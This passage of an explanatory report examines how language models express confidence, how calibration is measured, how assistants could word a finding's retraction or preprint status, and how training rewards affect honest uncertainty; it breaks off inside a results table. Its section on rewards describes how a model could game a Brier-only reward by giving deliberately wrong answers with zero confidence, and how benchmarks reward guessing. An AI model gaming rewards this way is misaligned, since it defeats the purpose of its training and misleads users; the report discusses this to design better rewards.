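### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter or number, that token's probability directly measures the model's confidence. Token probabilities work less well for sentences, because the model may divide the probability between "7 kg" and "seven kilograms", which mean the same weight. Companies often don't give users access to these probabilities.

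When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that number is generated text and may follow habits of wording more than any estimate. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in two of ten confidence ranges, around 85% and 95%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models put their own chance of winning a debate at about 73% on average, when the average should have been 50% because only one side can win.

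Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If two of ten further answers contradict the original one, the model's confidence in it is 80%. This is a good way to detect unreliable recall, because a model that makes up a figure will often give a different one next time. It takes more computation, and it misses any error that the model repeats every time.

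Hedging words such as "possibly" and "I think" are the form of confidence that most users see. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores how well they match a model's internal confidence in each assertion, which it estimates from agreement across repeated answers:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

One of its examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two assertions. Suppose the model makes both assertions every time someone asks, so its internal confidence in each is 1. If "possibly" lowers the decisiveness of the second to 0.5, the faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The hedge lowers the score even though it doesn't make the sentence less accurate.

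Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses those activations to predict some property of an answer. All these methods depend on what the model learned in training and on any documents in the prompt. If neither includes a paper's retraction, none of these methods can detect it.

### From early results to current models

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could estimate whether their own answers were correct. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the models did this poorly at first but improved greatly after seeing up to 20 examples. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question.

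OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model was less well calibrated after the training that turned it into an assistant. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 after its initial training on text and 0.074 after the assistant training, about ten times as high. These figures come from the token probabilities of the answer letters, so they don't show whether stated percentages got worse too.

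*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), the most recent broad test of stated percentages, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer to each and the probability that it was correct. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that are hard to know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

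| Model or baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration. The test is a weak basis for comparing models with people because it included only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

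ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that knows more can get a better score without judging its own knowledge any better.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, seem to be better calibrated than ordinary ones. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models and found better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons, though the exact count may be off because the paper prints identical results for two models, QwQ and Qwen3. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.029, against 0.084 for the ordinary version, and an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.68. On a harder set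 of questions, its ECE was still 0.209, against 0.246. These were open models from 2025 with about 32 billion parameters. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored clearly better with standard reasoning effort than with low effort, but high effort brought no further gain, which suggests that the benefit levels off.

A model can also be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked GPT-5 about dated facts on the US economy. It claimed to know only 38% of the values, yet it chose the right value for 76% of the facts that couldn't be answered by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 was overconfident in the overruling test by Zhang and colleagues, where its errors were mostly flat denials and hardly ever "unknown". Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

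### Do a model's hedges match its internal confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but consistently, so a regular user could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. They measured each model's internal confidence by the agreement across its repeated answers, then averaged it over the sentences where the model used a given hedge. They then checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

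For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. Knowing how much confidence "probably" reflects in GPT-5's trivia answers would therefore be a poor guide to its answers about medicine. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by only 0.12 on other sets, but partly because its internal confidence hardly differed from one hedge to the next. It also ranked its hedges inconsistently, with a correlation of 0.32 between sets, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.

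Much of the consistency in these rankings came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A hedge from such a model is some sign of doubt, but its choice between "likely" and "possibly" may mean little.

A model's stated confidence can also rise with how well known a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence ratings correlated at 0.31 with how well known the subject was, but at only 0.21 with whether the model had known the fact in question. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.38. This is a particular risk with retracted papers, because a paper can become famous long before a journal retracts it. A model may then be more confident about that paper than about a sound but obscure one.

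### Does confidence follow the strength of the evidence?

Medical and climate researchers often grade how well the evidence supports a claim, and two studies tested whether models could reproduce such grades. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 open-weight models one-sentence medical claims and asked them to grade the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The median model was right 22% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from random answers, and the correlation between the stated and actual grades was close to zero. These figures exclude six models that gave no usable grades under the simplest prompt.

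A probe trained on the models' activations gives only weak support for the idea that the models encode how strong the evidence for a claim is but don't express it. The probe got 47% of the grades right, but always answering "low" would have been right 49% of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. A classifier given only the words of each claim predicted the grades better than the probe did. The probe also did no better than chance on claims from a grading system that was not in its training data.

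The stated grades may not have been a fair test of the models either. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that Tayebi Arasteh had ranked by a score for risk of bias, and nobody could work out that ranking from one sentence about a trial's result. Still, people ask assistants about isolated claims like these, and they shouldn't rely on the grade such a model gives.

In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists label each main finding with a level of confidence, from low to very high. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from statements in these reports and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 48.7% of 300 statements, compared with 36.2% for three people without expertise in climate science. Nearly all the models overestimated the scientists' confidence, especially for statements labelled low or medium, where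 a warning matters most.

Part of the models' success probably came from the wording of the statements. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the 300 statements rather than labelling them all itself. The program looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and got 40.7% right. An assistant that judges evidence by its wording will tend to trust a boldly worded abstract regardless of the data behind it.

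With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 89.3% of the labels. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online with their labels, so the model may have just looked up the answers. That would be just as good for a user, because an assistant that can find an expert panel's own rating doesn't need to guess it.

Longer reasoning made the guesses worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without any reasoning and by 21% with a 384-token budget. Its accuracy peaked at 45% with a short chain of thought, fell to about 36% with a longer one, and recovered to 42% at the maximum. This need not contradict Yoon and colleagues, who measured whether models could tell if their own answers were right. A model can often check its answer to a question by working through it again, but it can't work out how many studies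 support a climate statement by reasoning for longer.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' stated confidence and the agreement across their repeated answers were both significantly higher when the prompt contained strong rather than weak evidence. But GPT-4o's token probabilities didn't accurately reflect how credible or detailed the evidence was. Higher confidence also didn't always come with higher accuracy, and in some tests of stated confidence, models were more accurate and better calibrated when the evidence came from a less credible source. Giving an assistant the full paper is therefore better than asking it to judge the evidence from memory, but its confidence is still only a rough guide.

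### Why good calibration does not reveal a retraction

Suppose journals later retract two of the ten clinical trials in the worked example, both of which the model described correctly with 90% confidence. The model's ECE is still 0.15, because the questions were about what the trials reported, which a retraction doesn't change. If an answer counted as correct only when it was accurate and the trial had not been retracted, the ECE would be 0.35 and the Brier score 0.385. The model's answers and confidence are the same under both scoring rules, so testing it only on what papers found can't show whether it is safe to use for retracted papers.

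Asking directly about retractions doesn't solve the problem, because retractions are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 papers, 120 of them retracted, a model could answer "not retracted" every time with 99.88% confidence. It would miss all 120 retractions and still have excellent scores, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0012.

A model's confidence also doesn't fall when a fact changes after its training cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. The models' training cutoffs were between September 2022 and June 2024, and some of the posts or companies had a new holder or owner since then. Existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or estimated correctness separated the changed facts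 from the unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, which is roughly chance.

A probe trained for this purpose did much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. The changes happened after the models' training data ended, so the probe probably picked up signs that a fact was about to change or belonged to a kind that often does. In a simulation in which an assistant could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a baseline that used how often such facts change. Elbadry and colleagues didn't test scientific papers. Retractions are far rarer than changes of football coach, so a similar probe for papers might work much less well.

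An assistant could try to allow for this by warning only about events after its training cutoff, but it would need an accurate estimate of where its knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. The model's stated knowledge of such facts extended to early 2023, about seven quarters too late. Monthly economic figures may be harder to retain than widely reported events, but retractions of ordinary papers also get little coverage. The three models in Thelwall's test missed most retractions from well before their cutoffs. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a paper is sound because it has no record of a retraction before its cutoff.

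Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes". Better hedging can't prevent these, because the model has no uncertainty to express. They propose that assistants with search tools use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to search. This makes sense for a date the model is unsure of, but it would often miss a retraction, since the assistant would skip the search for the well-known papers it remembers best. A safer rule is to have the software check every study or ruling that the answer relies on, however confident the model is.

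### Three uncertainties behind one hedge

Suppose a model with a June 2025 training cutoff and no web access is asked about the vinegar trial and answers, "The trial may have found that vinegar reduced weight by about 7 kg." The word "may" could mean that the model might be recalling the figure incorrectly, that the trial might be wrong, or that the journal might have withdrawn the paper since the cutoff. Each of these doubts needs different wording and a different check.

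| Question | Can repeated answers reveal the doubt? | Clearer sentence | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recall the trial correctly? | Often, because the figure would vary | "I'm giving the figure of 7 kg from memory, so it may be wrong." | Open the paper |
| Is the trial right? | No, because the paper does report 7 kg | "The trial had only 120 participants, and a published analysis argues that it is flawed." | Read the critique and look for other trials |
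| Has its status changed? | No, because the model has no newer information | "I haven't been able to check whether the journal has corrected or retracted the trial since June 2025." | Look up the DOI |

The wrong check can make the answer worse. If the user uploads the PDF from April 2024, the model can confirm that the paper reports a loss of 7 kg and will probably drop the "may". The answer then sounds more certain, even though the journal has retracted the result.

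A single percentage, like the word "may", doesn't show where a model's doubt comes from. Suppose the model is 60% sure that it remembers a finding correctly and, assuming it does, 95% sure that the finding is right. Multiplying the two gives 57%. If it is 95% sure of its memory and 60% sure of the finding, the result is also 57%. Opening the paper would remove most of the doubt in the first case and very little in the second, but a user who sees only "57%" can't tell which case applies.

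The questions are also connected, because a retraction is strong evidence that something is wrong with the finding. Once the assistant has looked up the DOI and found the September 2025 retraction notice, it has no reason to estimate how likely the trial is to be right. It should report the retraction and give the trial no weight. If the lookup finds no notice, little doubt remains about the trial's status, but its small size and the published critique are still reasons to doubt the finding, and the answer should mention them.

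## How should an answer word the status?

An assistant should state a finding's status in plain words next to the finding and explain what the status means for the user's decision. In experiments, many readers noticed a label such as "preprint" without concluding that the finding might change. But vague warnings can make people doubt sound findings as much as bad ones.

### What readers make of the word "preprint"

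*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five experiments in which people rated the credibility of research findings from 1 to 7. In four of them, some participants read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others read that the same findings came from preprints. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average ratings as Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

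| Participants | What the preprint group read | Loss of credibility (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | The word "preprint" | 0.18, not significant |
| 466 in the US | The word "preprint" | 0.14, not significant |
| 113 students in Germany | A long explanation of peer review and preprints | 0.70 |
| 727 in the US, in four groups | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 0.21 |
| | The same, with a short explanation from the authors | 0.25 |
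| | The same, with a short explanation from someone else | 0.33 |

In the remaining experiment, 52 people read the long explanation and then rated both kinds of publication side by side. They gave peer-reviewed articles 5.63 and preprints 4.00, a much larger gap than when each person saw only one kind.

Wingen and colleagues recommend adding the short explanation to preprints, which says that independent researchers usually evaluate an article's quality but have not yet evaluated this one. But the three preprint groups in the last experiment did not differ significantly in their credibility ratings, so saying only that nobody had reviewed the work did about as well. Ordinary readers may react less than these participants did, because the experiment excluded the roughly 30% of recruits who failed a comprehension check twice.

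A later test on the general public was less encouraging. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) showed 431 US adults and 837 students a news story about booster vaccines. Some versions called the study a preprint and added that outside experts had not yet evaluated it. Both groups noticed this disclosure, but only the students rated the science as less certain, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The disclosure did not directly change either group's trust in the scientists or the article, or their willingness to have a booster.

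Some readers may take the disclosure as a good sign. In the public sample, people who were more aware of it tended to see the science as more certain. Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, likewise found that disclosure had no overall effect but raised credibility among those who noticed it. Perhaps those readers valued the honesty, or perhaps they took "preprint" as a credential.

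Many people don't know the word "preprint". The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) describes a study in which over 1,700 US adults read news stories about preprints. Only 30% could then define the term in a way that showed some understanding, and among the general public only 17% could. Including a definition in the story helped students but hardly helped the general public. In the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint*, Ratcliff and Fleerackers advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and to warn readers that the findings may change. The warning seems more important for an assistant to include, because the public in Wicke's study didn't draw that conclusion themselves.

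An answer shouldn't oversell peer review. According to the blog Absolutely Maybe, peer-reviewed results shouldn't be called "validated" or "confirmed", since confirmation comes from other studies. All five findings in the experiments by Wingen and colleagues had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, yet Camerer and colleagues had failed to replicate two of them. So an assistant should write "outside experts haven't reviewed this yet" without suggesting that review would settle the matter.

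### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

Readers lose less trust when an answer gives the size of an uncertainty than when it only mentions that uncertainty exists. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this on 5,780 people in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate, such as UK unemployment. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a 7-point scale, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

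Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% in one of three versions. Those who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" found the figure slightly less certain but trusted it just as much.

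In the second experiment, readers got about the same impression of a number's uncertainty from "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot" higher or lower. Adding only the word "estimated" gave them no impression of uncertainty. An assistant therefore can't assume that readers will notice a single cautious word.

A statistical range doesn't show a finding's status. The range around the vinegar trial's result, for instance, would reflect chance variation between participants, not the irregularities in the data. An assistant should give the range if the study reports one and state the status separately.

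### Beliefs that outlast a retraction

People often keep using information after learning it was wrong. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often when the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

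In 2014, Tobias Greitemeyer found a similar effect with a retracted scientific paper. Readers who learned that the journal had retracted it for fabricated data believed its finding less than readers who didn't, but more than people who had never read about the study. The readers seem to have thought of reasons why the finding made sense, and the retraction didn't remove those reasons.

Corrected misinformation still influences people, but only slightly on average. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of corrected misinformation, with 6,527 participants, and found a correlation of only about 0.05. But corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim repeatedly and when the correction came late. All three conditions are common with retracted papers, so an assistant should give the reason for a retraction and a better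 answer to the user's question if there is one.

It is less clear whether the retraction should come before or after the finding. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false news headlines, with labels before, during or after each one. A week later, those who had seen the labels after the headlines were best at telling true from false. An assistant still has good reason to mention a retraction first, because a user may stop reading or copy only the opening sentence. It can then repeat, just after the figure, that the figure isn't evidence.

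### Hedges in AI answers

Readers are poor at telling whether an ordinary AI answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely each answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model was to be correct. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' default explanations scored about 0.6.

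The readers had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, perhaps because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a good one.

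Longer explanations also made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A long paragraph of caveats could therefore make an answer more convincing than a short caveat would, although the experiment didn't test caveats about a source's status.

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three each saw a different display: a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each doubtful word. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and the differences were not significant.

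The displays did change people's behavior. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the group without uncertainty information. People who saw the diagram clicked on links for only 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web less. Some users apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. A status sentence could have the same effect, so it should link to the journal's notice or the court's judgment and not just describe it.

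Links can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Linking to a retracted paper without saying it was retracted could make the claim look better supported than it would with no link.

Results on first-person hedging are mixed. In the 2023 experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues took as their model, 404 people answered eight medical questions, most of them with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. They got 64% right when the AI never hedged and 73% when half its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". With impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", they got 68%, which was not a significant improvement. People who saw no AI answers got 74%. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made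 users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

"I'm not sure" is the wrong wording when the doubt is a journal's, even if it works best as a warning. The assistant may be sure that the journal has issued an expression of concern. The first person is better suited to what the assistant itself did or couldn't do.

### Five parts of a status sentence

A complete statement of status includes what was found and by whom, where the finding stands now, when the assistant checked, why there is doubt, and what this changes. It may take two or three sentences. No published experiment seems to have tested all five parts together, but there is a reason to include each.

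If an answer names who reported a finding, the sentence stays true even if the finding is later overturned, and the user can see a conflict of interest. The answer should also say when several reports come from the same team or company.

An answer should state the status explicitly, in everyday words. Vague words such as "controversial" aren't enough, which is why Labenbacher and colleagues gave no credit for them. "The journal has withdrawn this paper" is clear to someone who has never heard of a retraction. An answer can include "preprint" as a search term, but it should put "outside experts haven't reviewed it" beside it.

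A date lets later readers see how old the status check is. It should be the date the assistant looked up the status, not the model's training cutoff or the paper's date.

Users can better judge how much of a finding to discard when they know why it is in doubt. The warehouse experiment suggests that giving a reason also helps readers stop relying on the old information.

Answers probably leave out the consequence for the user more often than any other part. Someone choosing a treatment needs to hear "this isn't a reason to change your medicine", and a journalist needs "don't quote this figure as evidence". Without such a sentence, a user has to work out the practical meaning of a status they may not understand.

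### Why a general disclaimer is not enough

Many assistants warn beside every answer that they can make mistakes. The same warning appears whether the answer relies on a sound trial or a retracted one, so it can't help the user tell which.

The notice is also about a different problem, since an assistant can report a retracted trial accurately and make no mistake of its own.

General notices can still help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust, and several of their own participants said they checked answers because they knew that AI makes errors. Yet participants who saw no uncertainty information accepted about half of the wrong answers. A disclaimer may encourage checking, but the user also needs to know which finding to check and what to look for.

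### Poor and better answers

The pairs below are illustrations, and all the cases except the vinegar trial are fictional. The assistant is answering on 5 December 2026.

| Case | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A preprint on a migraine drug | "A recent preprint suggests that the drug may reduce migraines, although more research is needed." | "In a trial of 240 people, the drug's manufacturer reported two fewer migraine days a month than with a placebo. Outside experts haven't reviewed the trial, and I found no second one when I searched today. The result could change, so don't stop a treatment that works for you because of it." |
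| A paper on a sleep spray, under an expression of concern | "A controversial study found that the spray adds 40 minutes of sleep." | "A university team reported in 2023 that the spray added 40 minutes of sleep a night. In August 2026 the journal warned that some of the data may be unreliable. As of today it has neither withdrawn nor cleared the paper, so I wouldn't buy the spray because of this study." |
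| The vinegar trial, which the user has uploaded for a summary | "People who took 15 mL of vinegar a day lost about 7 kg in twelve weeks. AI can make mistakes." | "The journal retracted this trial in September 2025 because statisticians couldn't replicate the results and found irregularities in the data. I confirmed this today. Your copy predates the retraction. It reports a loss of about 7 kg in twelve weeks, but that figure isn't evidence that vinegar works. Other trials, most of them weak, suggest about 1 kg." |
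| A privacy fine under appeal | "The shop broke privacy law and was fined €20 million, though it disputes this." | "The data regulator fined the shop €20 million in March 2026 for keeping customers' data too long. The shop has appealed. As of today no court has ruled or suspended the decision, so the regulator's order to delete old data still applies. You can ask the shop to delete yours." |

The poor answer about the migraine drug contains three hedges ("suggests", "may" and "more research is needed") but doesn't say that nobody has reviewed the trial. The same sentence could describe a large trial in a leading journal. The better answer states the result more precisely and is clearer about why it might change.

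The better answer says that the journal has issued an expression of concern about the sleep spray paper and hasn't reached a decision. It avoids suggesting misconduct, which an expression of concern does not establish. "Controversial" is less clear, because it could mean that rival researchers dislike the theory behind the spray.

The user who uploaded the vinegar trial asked for a summary and should still get one, since refusing would be unhelpful to someone writing about the retraction. The answer states that the paper was retracted, reports the 7 kg, and then reminds the user of the retraction. It also gives the smaller figure so that the user can replace the 7 kg with it.

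The poor answer about the fine treats the regulator's finding as settled and adds a denial that gives the user very little information. The better answer separates what the regulator decided from what applies during the appeal. If a court had suspended the order, its closing advice would have to change, as the different answers about the Italian fine on OpenAI showed.

### The cost of too many warnings

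A warning on a sound finding can harm people by leading them to ignore good evidence. Fleerackers points out in infoDOCKET's *Preprints Often Make News. Many People Don’t Know What They Are* that lots of preprints are fine and some are arguably better than many journal articles. A patient who dismisses every preprint could learn of a real safety problem with a drug months late, when a journal finally publishes it.

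The 2023 experiment on medical questions allows a rough estimate of the cost. Its hedges appeared at random, on right and wrong answers alike. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered the share of users who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised that share from 43.6% to 52.0%. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the hedge helps overall only when

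8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p

which means when p is below about 74%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would cost users about 28 correct answers in 1,000 and gain them only about four. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the real break-even point could be quite different. The general lesson is more secure: a warning that appears regardless of the evidence does more harm as the assistant gets better.

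Full status sentences also make answers longer. The better answers above are about 50 to 60 words each, so an overview of ten studies would need 500 words or more just for the statuses. An assistant can shorten the overview by grouping the studies: "Three of these ten studies are preprints that outside experts haven't reviewed, and the overall result is the same without them."

Readers may also stop noticing status warnings that they see repeatedly. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many of those alerts were unimportant, and people who see many unimportant alerts learn to dismiss the important ones too. Nobody seems to have measured whether the same happens with status warnings in AI answers, but users probably read the twentieth identical caveat less carefully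 than the first.

Warning users about only some findings can also mislead them about the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the unlabelled false ones more believable. If an assistant sometimes reports retractions, users may similarly assume that it has checked everything else. The assistant should therefore check every finding it relies on, even if it mentions the status of only a few, and say when it couldn't check one.

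### When to leave the status out

When deciding whether to mention that a finding is provisional, an assistant should consider what the user could lose if the finding is wrong and whether the answer depends on it. The answer doesn't depend on the finding if removing it from the draft leaves the conclusion unchanged and just as well supported.

| | The answer holds without the finding | The answer depends on the finding |
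|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | Leave the status out | Add a few words, such as "in a study that nobody has reviewed yet" |
| Health, money, legal rights or someone's reputation at stake | Use the stronger evidence, or add a few words | Give all five parts |

If someone asks out of curiosity why cats purr, and one of the four studies behind the answer is a preprint that agrees with the others, mentioning its status would only distract. If the preprint is the only source for a surprising new explanation, a few words about its status are enough. Someone who wants to stop taking a blood thinner because of a single preprint should get a full statement of its status at the start of the answer.

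The table applies to preprints and to decisions under appeal, but not to findings that a journal has retracted or a court has annulled. The assistant should leave those out or say what happened to them, even when little is at stake, because the responsible body has already withdrawn its support. If the assistant uses a paper that has an expression of concern, it should mention that too, because such a paper is much more likely to be retracted than an ordinary one.

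An assistant should repeat a finding's status when the user is about to act on the finding or pass it on to someone who hasn't seen the earlier answer. For example, a student who asked about the sleep spray out of interest may later want to put the 40-minute figure in a report, or ask where to buy the spray for a parent. The assistant doesn't need to repeat the status in every reply.

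## How can models be trained and tested to handle status?

Developers can train a model to express doubt and to look up a finding's status, but its training data can't include retractions that happen later. A good test should therefore check whether a model's answers change when a finding's status does. No published test involving retracted papers or overturned rulings seems to do this yet.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

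A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right year for a retraction, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Even at a 1% chance, guessing would score higher on average. A model that always guesses will therefore tend to outscore one that knows the same things but says "I don't know" when unsure.

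Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer with made-up details.

Their remedy is to put the penalty for mistakes in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance that the model is right, answering earns on average

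p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline to answer. One that is 90% sure would expect 0.6 points and should answer.

This scoring could reduce invented details about retractions. A model can't work out the date of a retraction from other facts, just as it can't work out a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after initial training, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. The notice for an ordinary retracted paper may well appear once or not at all, which would help to explain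 the invented volume numbers that Thelwall found.

The remedy helps much less when the question is whether a journal has retracted a paper. A model that knows only that 0.12% of papers are retracted can be 99.88% sure that "not retracted" is right. The penalty for a mistake would have to exceed 0.9988/0.0012, or about 832 points, before "I don't know" became the better answer. A grader should therefore reward the model for checking a paper's status as well as for admitting doubt.

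Kalai and colleagues also expect specialised tests for made-up answers to achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. The same objection applies to a specialised test for retractions. But a developer can use the test's scoring to train its own models, whatever the public benchmarks reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence in each answer and rewarded it with

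reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. The table shows what a model would earn for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
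| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating 70% confidence. When its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, less than the average of 0.49 for answering with an honest 70%.

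Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, would not work because it has no upper limit. A model that honestly reported 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. ECE is the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

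| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on six other question sets | ECE on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the initial training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

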